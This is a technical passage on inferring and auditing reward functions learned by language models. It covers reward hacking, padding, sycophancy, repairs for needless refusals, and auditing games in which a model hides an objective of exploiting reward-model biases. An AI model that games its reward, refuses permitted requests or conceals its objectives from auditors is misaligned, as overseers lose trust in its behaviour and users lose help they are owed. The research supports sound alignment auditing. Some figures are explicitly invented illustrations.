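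Language models make these estimates harder. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's adjustment evaluates a learned reward on cases unlike its training data, where its values are unreliable. An auditor has the same problem when averaging over replies that neither the target nor the baseline would write.

### Small average errors and large losses

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*, a paper listed in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, states a further problem in its title. Training error is averaged over the behaviour in the data, but optimising the learned reward changes the behaviour, so the error may be larger on the new behaviour.

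Suppose a baseline answers directly 50% of the time, writes gibberish once in 10,000 replies and pads the rest. The training reward is 1 for a direct answer, 0 for padding and −10 for gibberish. The inferred reward is identical except that it gives gibberish 2. Its average error on the baseline's replies is 0.0012, and its correlation with the training reward is 0.97. The exponential formula gives the result of training the baseline on the inferred reward with different KL penalties:

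| Penalty β | Gibberish | Average inferred reward | Average training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 1.02 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.81 | −7.96 |

With a strong penalty, the error hardly matters. With a weak one, the inferred reward keeps rising while the training reward collapses.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward with this flaw, called Mirage, for their maze. It matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. EPIC distance, like an average error, only reflects the cases it covers, and neither an expert's paths nor random movements often pass that spot. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was therefore only 0.00005 on the expert's paths and 0.017 on random movements, but it was 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random movements.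 Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward.

The same thing happens without deliberate sabotage. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. In each, a substitute reward correlated with the true one under ordinary behaviour. In traffic control, for example, the substitute was average vehicle speed and the true reward was short commutes. When they optimised the substitute, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below its starting level. They prove that a suitable penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour can prevent this, and that the penalty needs to be stronger when the correlation is weaker.

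Accuracy on paired choices has similar limits. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) fitted ten reward models to the same comparisons with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and measured how well policies trained on the others scored under it. Accuracy correlated with these scores at 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several drafts, and at 0.64 after reinforcement learning. Reward models of similar accuracy could still produce policies of very different quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports little or no correlation between the accuracy of DPO's implicit rewards and the quality of the trained model.

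The evidence is mixed on whether testing on the trained model's own replies solves this problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models that were accurate only on other models' replies tended to cause reward hacking. But Wen and colleagues found that using replies from the model they were about to train didn't consistently improve the forecast. An auditor should probably test on both kinds of replies and give extra weight to high-scoring replies that look odd.

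### Retraining the baseline on the inferred reward

The auditor can search for such replies automatically by retraining the baseline model on the inferred reward and comparing the result with the target system. This can expose flaws such as the fragments that Bou and colleagues' first-round reward produced.

The comparison needs a new policy trained on the inferred reward, because some IRL methods train a reward and a policy together, and that policy can perform well even when the reward is poor. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of one such method, adversarial IRL, in their first maze. The policies trained alongside the rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the final rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

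McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar failure in rewards learned from paired comparisons. In a simulated running task, they varied how much training the original policy received while they collected the comparisons. With more training, that policy improved, but new policies trained on the learned reward did worse. Their explanation is that a skilled policy supplies comparisons between good runs, so the reward model learns little about how to get from bad behaviour to good. They didn't see the effect in small grid environments. The effect is probably milder for a language model that starts from a competent baseline, but it is a reason to include poor replies in the data.

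Averaging several reward models can help. In a task with two rooms, single reward models often gave falsely high scores to parts of the room that the original policy rarely visited, and many new policies failed. With the average of five models, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

The length of training also affects the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on repaired rewards in three environments and got near-optimal results in all of them, but performance in a glucose monitoring task deteriorated when training ran much longer. An auditor should match the target's training length and penalty for the main comparison, then train for longer to look for hidden flaws in the inferred reward.

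If the retrained model behaves differently from the target, the inferred reward may be wrong, or the training algorithm may have failed to optimise it. If the two models behave alike, the inferred reward may still differ from the target's original objective. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. An agent trained on either the user's preferences or the learned reward goes to A. If A becomes unavailable, the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, which the user likes least.

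For language models, perfect retraining on the log-probability ratio between the target and baseline models, with the same β, reproduces any target exactly, even one that was never trained on a reward. Success therefore shows only that the reward is sufficient to produce the behaviour from that baseline under that training procedure.

Testing an inferred reward in new environments can reveal more about it, though a single success may be luck. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that closely matched the true one in its training environment. Adding a second goal distorted the learned reward's values, but the reward still led to a good policy. In another environment, it would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal. An auditor could remove the target's favourite option, then compare the target's behaviour with that of a model retrained on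 the inferred reward. The auditor could also check whether the retrained model matches the target more closely than a model fine-tuned on the target's transcripts does.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Even a correct reward may not predict what an agent does in a new environment, because the agent's choices also depend on what it expects its actions to cause. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an observer can predict an agent without knowing its model of the world. They assume that the agent maximises a utility the observer can measure, and that it is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it.

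Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The results also depend on blood pressure, which has two levels. There are five equally common types of patient:

| Patient type | Blood pressure | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

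The observer can't see the types, only how often each blood pressure and result occur together under each treatment. B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the AI prefers B. The hospital then starts treating patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1.

Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. The other 60% of patients have never had blood pressure at level 1, so the data don't show how the treatments would work for them. In one world model that fits all the data, B now works for 80% of patients and A for 20%. In another, B works for 40% and A for 80%. An AI with the first model would choose B, and an AI with the second would choose A.

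The observer can still put bounds on the difference between the two treatments' success rates, as the AI believes them to be. Patients of types 1 and 4 for whom B succeeds make up 40% of all patients, and those for whom A succeeds make up 20%, so B leads by 0.2. The unknown 60% of patients could raise or lower that lead by up to 0.6, so B's success rate minus A's lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any data, the difference could lie between −1 and 1. The data narrow the range but don't show which treatment the AI believes is more successful.

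The observer could rule out A if enough patients were already at level 1. If a share q of patients were at that level, and the success rates were still 100% for B and 50% for A, those patients would contribute 0.5q to B's overall lead. The unknown part could favour A by at most 1 − q, so the observer could rule out A once q exceeded two thirds. Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching the agent in several environments tightens the limits. An auditor should therefore look for environments that already resemble the expected deployment.

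These calculations assume that the observer knows the AI's utility, but an auditor with an inferred reward doesn't. Suppose the AI has its own measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when the official measure is good. The gap can then lie between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows of no connection between the two measures, the range goes back to −1 to 1. The range is also −1 to 1 if the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change but the observer doesn't know what, even if the observer knows the utility exactly.

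The limits allow for every world model that fits the data, however strange, so a real system may be more predictable than they suggest. An auditor who makes a narrower prediction assumes the system doesn't hold the stranger beliefs, and should register that assumption along with the prediction.

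## Reading the inferred reward and repairing what it reveals

An inferred reward can predict new behaviour well and still be unreadable. The reward network that Beigi and colleagues fit has 98 million parameters, and nobody can tell which behaviour it rewards by looking at them. An auditor can translate such a network into a readable form or choose a readable form from the start. Researchers have fitted weighted sums, cognitive models and sparse features to the behaviour of trained language models. The best examples of reward code come instead from demonstrations by bots and people, and the best examples of written rubrics come from reward models.

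### Weighted sums

The simplest readable reward has one weight for each named feature. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) fits such a reward to language models' choices between profiles of immigration applicants. The utility of a profile is the sum of the weights on its attributes, and the choice probabilities follow a multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. The study applies the same formula to public data from an earlier experiment with human participants, so readers can compare the models with people. Only the ratios between weights are comparable, because the group that chooses less consistently will have smaller weights throughout.

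The size of a weight also depends on the units of its feature. Suppose the chat model's inferred reward gives 0.004 for each extra word and 0.5 for each caveat. If a padded answer has 300 extra words and one extra caveat, the words add 1.2 to the reward and the caveat adds only 0.5, even though the weight on caveats is much larger. An auditor should therefore report each weight multiplied by a typical change in its feature.

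A short list of weights can work well when researchers pick the right features, as they did with the three distances in the maze study. A reader learns little from the weights that Bou and colleagues fit, because the features are unnamed activations. A weighted sum also can't represent that refusing is right for one prompt and wrong for another, unless the auditor adds a feature such as "refuses a dangerous request".

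### Reward functions as code

A program can express such conditions directly. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward function in Python. The language model is given examples of expert behaviour and writes several functions that should score this behaviour above random behaviour. An evolutionary search then improves them. At each step, the method picks functions that separate the two kinds of behaviour well, gives the language model their code and some states they scored incorrectly, and prompts it for corrected versions. The best functions are kept for the next step.

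Sapora and colleagues tried this on simulated robots, on recordings of people using Android phones, and on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks for which a hand-written bot supplied the demonstrations. On many of the BabyAI tasks, agents trained on the code did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In a task that involved opening two doors, agents trained on code produced from eight demonstrations always succeeded. Agents trained by a standard imitation method, which learns a neural network instead of code, succeeded 37% of the time with 2,000 demonstrations. The code did worse when the agent had to open the door that matched a key's colour, with agents trained on it succeeding 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

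The function for setting a timer on an Android phone gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for typing the first digits correctly, and 100 once all the digits match the request. An auditor who reads this code can see that the timer doesn't have to start for the agent to earn the 100. The function for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is much less informative. It gives a reward for two unnamed numbers being negative and for a third being positive, because they usually are for the expert. The code is valid, but a reader can't tell from it what the robot is trying to do.

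The language model's common sense helps the method, but it is also the main risk for an audit. It is probably why eight demonstrations can be enough, since a language model can guess what people usually want from a timer. The Android code also takes the user's instruction as an input, so the method doesn't have to discover the goal. But an auditor is often looking for a goal that no one would guess, and a language model may write a sensible reward where the system has a strange one. Even with ordinary goals, the reward functions sometimes left out part of the task. For the two doors, they often ignored which had to be opened first, and in a sorting task they sometimes ignored where the agent dropped the objects. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant counterexample easily fixes such errors, but someone has to supply it.

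Code also handles raw images badly, and Sapora and colleagues suggest letting it call trained models. Similarly, a program can count words and stock phrases in text, but it would need another model to judge whether a caveat was necessary.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, written in ordinary language, that a language model can use to judge replies. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGO, a method from OpenAI that looks for the rubric that best reproduces a reward model's choices. One language model writes candidate rubrics. A second, the judge, uses each rubric to compare pairs of replies, and ARGO measures how closely the judge's preference probabilities match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to write rubrics that match more closely.

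The researchers applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on feedback from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on feedback from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The first model's rubric put relevance and concrete results above accuracy, and rewarded usable content even with "minor inaccuracies". It also rewarded replies that accepted the user's premise and answered confidently. The expert-trained model's rubric rewarded short, direct answers and penalised invented details and false claims to have used a tool. Some of the difference may arise because the two groups saw different prompts and replies.

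In another test, ARGO examined a reward model trained on people's judgements of how web pages looked. The rubric ranked layout and typography above usability, and in the researchers' example the reward model did prefer an attractive page with broken buttons. A developer who knew this could add a separate test for working buttons before using the reward model for training.

The rubrics were about 76% accurate on held-out pairs from the ordinary users, compared with 50% for guessing. Rubrics fitted directly to the users' own choices were about 64% accurate, probably because the reward model smooths out noise in individual judgements. Since the rubrics still get about one pair in four wrong, they can help an auditor notice a bias, but the auditor shouldn't assume that they list every bias.

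Some of the reward may also remain hidden in the judge. Early rubrics for the experts' reward model had explicit weights and rules, such as a cap on the score of any reply with an invented citation. Later rubrics were more accurate but dropped most of these rules and left the judge to combine the criteria. To check how much the rubric's text contributes, an auditor could give the same rubric to a different judge and also run the original judge without a rubric.

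ARGO describes what a reward model favours, but a language model trained against that reward model may not have learned the same preferences. The method could be adapted to describe a system's behaviour by replacing the reward model's choices with labels showing which reply came from the target system and which from the baseline. The rubric would then describe how the two systems' replies differ. Sodhi and colleagues also leave open whether editing a rubric and training on the edited version would remove an unwanted preference.

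### A cognitive model of polite speech

Cognitive scientists write formulas for how people weigh competing motives, with a named parameter for each motive. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* fits one of these formulas to the choices of language models that comment on someone's cake or poem. The probability of a remark is proportional to

exp( α · [ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre] )

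U_inf is the log probability that the listener works out the speaker's true rating. U_soc is the average rating the listener infers, so it is higher for kinder remarks. U_pre measures how well the remark conveys the impression the speaker wants to give. The parameter φ describes that impression, from 0 (kind) to 1 (informative). The three ω are the weights of the motives, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best remark.

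Suppose a cake deserves one star and the speaker can only call it "terrible" or "not amazing". A listener who hears "terrible" assigns probability 0.8 to one star and expects 1.2 stars on average. A listener who hears "not amazing" assigns probability 0.2 to one star and expects 2.5 on average. Ignoring the third motive, a speaker with α = 3 and weights of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness says "terrible" 85% of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, this falls to 34%. The fitting procedure infers the weights from such percentages.

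The study fitted the formula to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Models that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than models that didn't, so they seemed to put more weight on appearing informative. But the comparison was between different models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet without reasoning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with it, so the difference may come from other changes between versions.

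Instructions had clearer effects. When told to be informative, the models put more weight on information, and when told to make someone feel good, they put less weight on it and φ fell sharply. People given the same goals in an earlier experiment changed much less. The researchers had predicted that a sycophantic speaker, who wants to seem kind more than to be kind, would have a low φ, a high ω_pre, and low weights on actual information and kindness. All three model families showed this pattern when told to make someone feel good. The pattern would be more convincing as a sign of sycophancy if models trained to be sycophantic also showed it, which the researchers recommend testing.

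The fit is rather weak. On held-out data, the mean squared error was 0.03, against 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters, which are an easy baseline to beat. If the error is averaged over the probabilities of the eight possible remarks, the typical error is √0.03, or about 0.17, which is larger than the average remark's probability of 0.125. The parameters are named after goals in a theory of human politeness, and according to the study, these may not be the goals that best describe a language model. If a model simply favoured negated remarks like "not amazing", the formula could only represent that habit as a mixture of its three goals.

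### Reconstructing five known reward models

Beigi and colleagues fit the target's behaviour with an opaque network, then make the network readable. Their method, IR³, begins with the contrastive loss described earlier, which trains the network to find the target's reply among four from the baseline. To test the method, they used five known reward models to train targets from the same baseline, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-2-7B. They inferred a reward from each target's replies and compared it with the known one. They also retrained the baseline on each inferred reward and had GPT-4 compare the retrained model's replies with the target's.

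| Known reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked the same way | Overlap in top 10% of replies | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

These are good results, but the paper's introduction overstates them. It claims a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration, but only Ultra-RM reaches that. It also claims win rates within two percentage points of 50%, which RM-Safe narrowly misses and ArmoRM-8B misses by more. The results also depend on plenty of data. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 contrastive pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, and did not improve with 100,000.

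A second comparison set the retrained model against simpler ways of copying the target:

| Model | KL divergence from the target | Average known reward | Win rate against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the target's replies | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on the inferred reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO, preferring the target's replies | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
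| Target | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Retraining on the inferred reward recovered 94% of the target's gain in reward over the baseline, slightly less than the 96–99% that Beigi and colleagues claim. DPO came closer to the target on every measure, as the researchers expected, but it produces no separate reward network to analyze.

The KL column is harder to interpret. Retraining only about halved the divergence from the target, while the win rate rose from 18.2% to 48.1%. The figures are probably averages per token. They can't be divergences between whole replies, because a divergence of 0.046 would then mean that the baseline and the target differed by at most √(0.046/2), or 15 percentage points, in the probability of any outcome, and the baseline would win at least 35% of comparisons instead of 18.2%. If they are averages per token, a divergence of 0.024 adds up to 4.8 over 200 tokens, so the retrained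 model may still write quite differently from the target. The figures are also uncertain, since for three of the five reward models the 95% interval around the retrained model's divergence includes 0.046, the baseline's divergence from the target.

A win rate near 50% shows only that GPT-4 judged the two models' replies about equally good. That could happen even if one model padded its answers and the other refused too often, so an auditor should also compare how often each model pads and refuses.

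### A scorecard for one reply

To read the network, Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of features taken from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at a time. They train it on the activations just before the reward network's final step. That step is linear, so a sum of features in the activations becomes a sum of contributions to the reward:

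R(x, y) ≈ ω₁f₁(x, y) + ω₂f₂(x, y) + … + c

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, ωᵢ is a fixed coefficient and c is a constant. The training objective also penalises errors that would change the reward, so that the dictionary covers the features that affect the score.

The scorecard shows which features raise the reward, but not which of them are undesirable. For that, Beigi and colleagues need a set of replies that someone has labelled as hacked. They compute a hacking index for each feature:

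index = (average contribution on hacked replies − average on ordinary replies) / standard deviation on ordinary replies

They flag a feature if its index is above 2 and its average contribution on hacked replies is positive. The numbers in this scorecard for one padded answer from the chat model are invented:

| Feature | Activation | Coefficient | Contribution | Average, hacked | Average, ordinary | Standard deviation | Index |
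|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Restates the answer | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| Adds caveats | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Drifts off topic | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

Without the constant, the padded reply scores 3.0, and a direct answer with the same first row and nothing else would score 1.8. The index flags only restatement. With that feature removed, the padded reply still scores higher, 2.1 to 1.8, because caveats fall just short of the index's threshold, so they still add to its score.

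A more general weakness of the index is that it tends to be low for habits that are common in ordinary replies. Suppose a feature with a positive coefficient is either on or off, and is on in every hacked reply and a share p of ordinary ones. Its index is then √((1 − p)/p), whatever the coefficient, which is above 2 only if p is below 20%. The chat model pads 60% of its answers, which gives an index of 0.8. Even if the ordinary replies all came from the baseline, which pads 30%, the index would be only 1.5. Features with graded activations can score higher, but an auditor should still look at how often each habit occurs as well as its index.

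Beigi and colleagues support the threshold with a permutation test, which checks how often random samples of ordinary replies reach the same index. The test is easy to pass because, with 100 replies in the sample, chance would typically move the index by only about 0.1. A feature that passes is more active on the hacked replies, but it may reflect their topic or format rather than the hacking.

### The features for length and refusal

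In a setting where the target had learned to write long answers, the index flagged 22 features. GPT-4o labelled them, and the researchers grouped the labels into verbose elaboration (8 features), restatement (6), unnecessary caveats (5) and list-like padding (3). In a setting where the target refused too often, the index flagged 19 features related to refusal templates (7), deference and hedging (7) and appeals to safety (5).

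Beigi and colleagues' claim that their method finds these patterns "without being told what to look for" is only partly true, because the labelled replies already indicated what to look for. GPT-4o also based each feature's label on the text from the hacked replies that activated the feature most strongly. A feature that responds to every list, useful or not, would look like padding if all the examples came from padded replies.

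Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained a sparse autoencoder on high-reward and low-reward mathematical reasoning. A small set of features separated the two well, but they mostly tracked whether the solution was finished, so it would have been an easy mistake to label them features of good reasoning. The final answer was boxed in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones, and a simple text classifier could also tell the two groups apart. An auditor can guard against such mislabelling by labelling features on ordinary replies and checking each label on replies that differ in only one respect, such as the number of caveats.

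The researchers then added up the flagged features' contributions to each reply and used the size of the total to detect hacking. The results are given as the probability that a hacked reply scores above an ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Setting | Flagged features | Simple heuristic | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic reward hacking | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Length | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
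| Refusal | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The features beat the alternatives in every setting, though a simple heuristic came fairly close for length. The paper's abstract claims a precision above 90%, meaning that over 90% of the replies the method flags are hacked. No table reports precision at a particular cut-off. The closest figure, which roughly averages precision over all cut-offs, is between 0.78 and 0.84. Precision may exceed 90% at a strict cut-off, but the method would then miss more hacked replies.

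This diagnosis needs labelled examples, which is the main limit on what it can discover. Beigi and colleagues say that 100 to 500 are enough, but that collecting them requires some idea of what hacking looks like. An auditor without labels could still use the scorecard to compare the target with the baseline. Because the reward is a sum over features, the difference in average reward between the two models can be split into one term per feature. The largest terms would show what training had changed most, and the auditor could then judge which changes the developers had intended.

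### Whether a feature is a cause

Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders directly to reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into a reward model so that each score can be traced to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety features in an existing reward model and tests them by corrupting and cleaning the preference data. Like ARGO, these methods describe the reward model, not the behaviour of a system trained on it.

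A large contribution to a score isn't always a cause of it. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) divided the scores of two widely used reward models into contributions from the parts of each layer, then swapped each part's activations between a preferred and a rejected reply and measured how much the score changed. The two measures would have had a strong positive correlation if large contributions were important causes, but the average rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03.

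This problem affects Beigi and colleagues' scorecard less than it might seem. Their features come just before a linear step, so removing one changes the score by exactly that feature's contribution, apart from the autoencoder's errors. But the scorecard doesn't show which words in a reply activated the feature. It also describes a network the researchers trained themselves, and the target may not contain anything similar.

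### Four repairs

Once the index flags features, Beigi and colleagues split the inferred reward into a clean part and a hacking part. They then fine-tune the target in one of four ways. The first three use a KL penalty or similar constraint to keep the new model close to the old one.

- Clean reward: train on the clean part alone.
- Penalty: train on the clean part minus a multiple η of the hacking part.
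- Cap: train on the clean part while keeping the average hacking part below a limit, typically 10–20% of its original value.
- Distillation: sample 16 replies to each prompt, choose the one that scores best with the penalty, discard it if its hacking part is still too large, and fine-tune the target on the rest.

In the invented scorecard, the clean reward would still favour the padded answer. A penalty with η = 1 would lower its score to 1.2, below the direct answer's 1.8. Beigi and colleagues' results also favour the penalty over the clean reward:

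| Method | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Longer but worse | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 42% | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 32% | 56.2% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| Clean reward | 4.21 | 0.62 | 21% | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Penalty | 4.38 | 0.41 | 16% | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
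| Cap | 4.35 | 0.45 | 15% | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 24% | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

The first two columns of results come from the synthetic setting, where the target trained on an imperfect proxy and a separate reward measured true quality. The next two come from the length setting, and the last two from the refusal setting. All four repairs beat the length penalty on every measure. The penalty cut needless refusals by almost two thirds without making the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

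Beigi and colleagues rank the penalty and the cap first, then the clean reward, then distillation. Distillation had the highest win rate at equal length, so this order is not consistent, although they call it that. Distillation also needs only 5 to 10 GPU-hours, against 20 to 50 for the other repairs, so it may be the best choice for a developer who mainly wants better answers of the same length.

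The paper also claims that the repairs keep the model's capabilities within 3% of the original. This may be true, but the published tables report general knowledge and mathematics scores only for the models retrained on the full inferred reward, not for the repaired ones. They also give no error bars for the repairs.

Still, the repairs are better evidence that the flagged features matter than GPT-4o's labels are, because the tests measure changes in behaviour. Further training can change a model in many ways, so a useful control would be to penalise the same number of randomly chosen features. If that also reduced padding and refusals, the repairs would be weaker evidence that the flagged features matter.

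A repaired model could also learn new ways to score well. Penalising restatement might encourage another kind of filler that the autoencoder has no feature for. An auditor can look for this by rerunning the contrastive comparison with the repaired model as the target and the unrepaired one as the baseline. The new inferred reward should favour direct answers, and any other feature with a large contribution would be a side effect of the repair.

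## Using an inferred reward in an alignment audit

An alignment audit examines an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviour, usually before release. An inferred reward can help an auditor check whether training instilled the intended objective, whether it added an unintended one, and whether an update changed the system's priorities.

### What each audit question requires

| Question | Access | Comparison | Evidence |
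|---|---|---|---|
| Did training instil the intended objective? | Replies from the target and its baseline, and the developers' written brief | Inferred reward against the brief | Correct predictions on prompts where the brief and its likeliest substitutes call for different replies |
| Did training add an unintended objective? | The same, with features that go beyond the brief | Features with large contributions against the brief | An effect that remains when the intended features don't vary |
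| Did an update change the system's priorities? | Both versions and one set of prompts | New version against old | A change larger than the differences between repeated fits to one version |

For the first question, the accuracy of the inferred reward is hard to interpret. When Bou and colleagues audited models trained for helpfulness, the inferred reward picked out the trained model's reply in 72.5% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. These accuracies may be close to the best possible. For the chat model, even the exact log-ratio reward would pick out the trained model's reply only 65.5% of the time (counting ties as half), because both models sometimes write all three kinds of reply.

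An unintended objective is harder to find because the auditor has to include it in the feature map. An auditor who can query the training reward can search it for candidates. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) use a language model to propose and refine descriptions of a reward model's biases. They find that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours replies with invented content or redundant spacing. Few auditors would have thought to include redundant spacing in a feature map. The auditor still has to check whether the trained model exploits any bias found this way.

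Log ratios add up across successive versions of a model, which makes the versions easy to compare. Suppose the developers saved a version of the chat model halfway through RLHF that answers directly 40% of the time, pads 40% and refuses 20%. The log odds of padding over a direct answer rose by 0.51 in the first half of training and by 0.69 in the second, for the same total of 1.20 as before. Reading these figures as changes in reward assumes that the KL penalty stayed the same throughout.

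### Auditing the chat model for padding

Suppose users complain that the chat model's answers are too long. (The figures in this example are invented.) The developers' brief rules out padding. The auditor can sample the trained model and its baseline but can't see the training reward. The auditor hypothesizes that RLHF made the model more likely to pad its answers.

There are several rival explanations. The baseline may have padded just as much, which a comparison of the two models will show. Training may have rewarded complete answers, with padding as a side effect, or it may have rewarded caution. The auditor writes these down, along with the results that would count against each, and then collects 300 harmless questions with a one-fact answer, 300 with several parts and 300 about activities with a real hazard, such as using a ladder. Each model answers each question once. People who don't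 know which model wrote a reply mark it as padded if they could cut a sentence without losing anything the user needs. Leaving out refusals, the results are:

| Questions | Baseline pads | Trained model pads | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 38% | 67% | 1.20 |
| Several parts | 50% | 75% | 1.10 |
| Real hazard | 60% | 82% | 1.11 |

Each change has a standard error of about 0.2, so the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. If training had mainly rewarded completeness, the change would be largest for questions with several parts and close to zero for one-fact questions. If it had mainly rewarded caution, the change would be largest for the hazard questions. The simplest reward that fits has a single weight of about 1.14 on padding, meaning training roughly tripled the odds of padding.

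The auditor should also read the pairs that this reward ranks wrongly. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) concentrate the fitting itself on pairs that the reward misranks or scores almost equally. They report that the resulting rewards are better than those from standard IRL at capturing what RLHF taught a model. But even a perfect reward would misrank many pairs, so an auditor who tries to explain all of them will end up fitting noise.

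Next comes a test with changed incentives. The auditor gives both models a system prompt saying that users pay by the word and want the shortest complete answer. With this prompt, the baseline pads 20% of its answers to one-fact questions. Before running the trained model, the auditor registers three predictions:

| Explanation | Predicted padding |
|---|---|
| Training added a fixed weight on padding | 44% |
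| The model pads because it expects users to like it | About 20% |
| The model pads by rote, whatever the prompt | 67% |

The trained model pads 184 of 400 answers, or 46%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. This rate fits the first prediction and rules out the others. But a writing habit that makes padding more likely without making it certain would also add a fixed amount to the log odds, so the test can't distinguish such a habit from a preference.

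For that, the auditor has the trained model choose between finished drafts, in random order and without the new system prompt. As before, a liking for padding predicts 67% padded choices, and a habit that affects only writing predicts 50%. The model picks the padded draft in 208 of 400 cases, or 52%, so it probably pads from habit. The auditor could sign this finding:

On harmless English questions, RLHF roughly tripled the odds that the model pads its answer. The increase is similar for simple, complex and hazardous topics, and on simple questions it persists even when the model is told that users want brevity. This increase conflicts with the design brief, but the model shows no preference for padded text when choosing between finished drafts, so the evidence does not establish that it values padding.

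The developers can act on this without knowing whether to call the tendency a preference. They could also test whether the training reward favours padding by scoring padded and direct versions of the same answers with their reward model.

### The hidden-objective auditing game

The padding audit started from a correct suspicion. To test whether auditors can find a problem without being told about it, researchers use auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a known flaw and other teams try to discover it. In the best-known game (Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025), the model had learned to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams detected the objective.

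People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic had AI agents play it instead. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their first hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

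*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) released a copy of the model for other researchers to audit. The biases the model exploits are fictional, so an outsider can't recognise them from its replies alone. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports a 0% detection rate for standard techniques.

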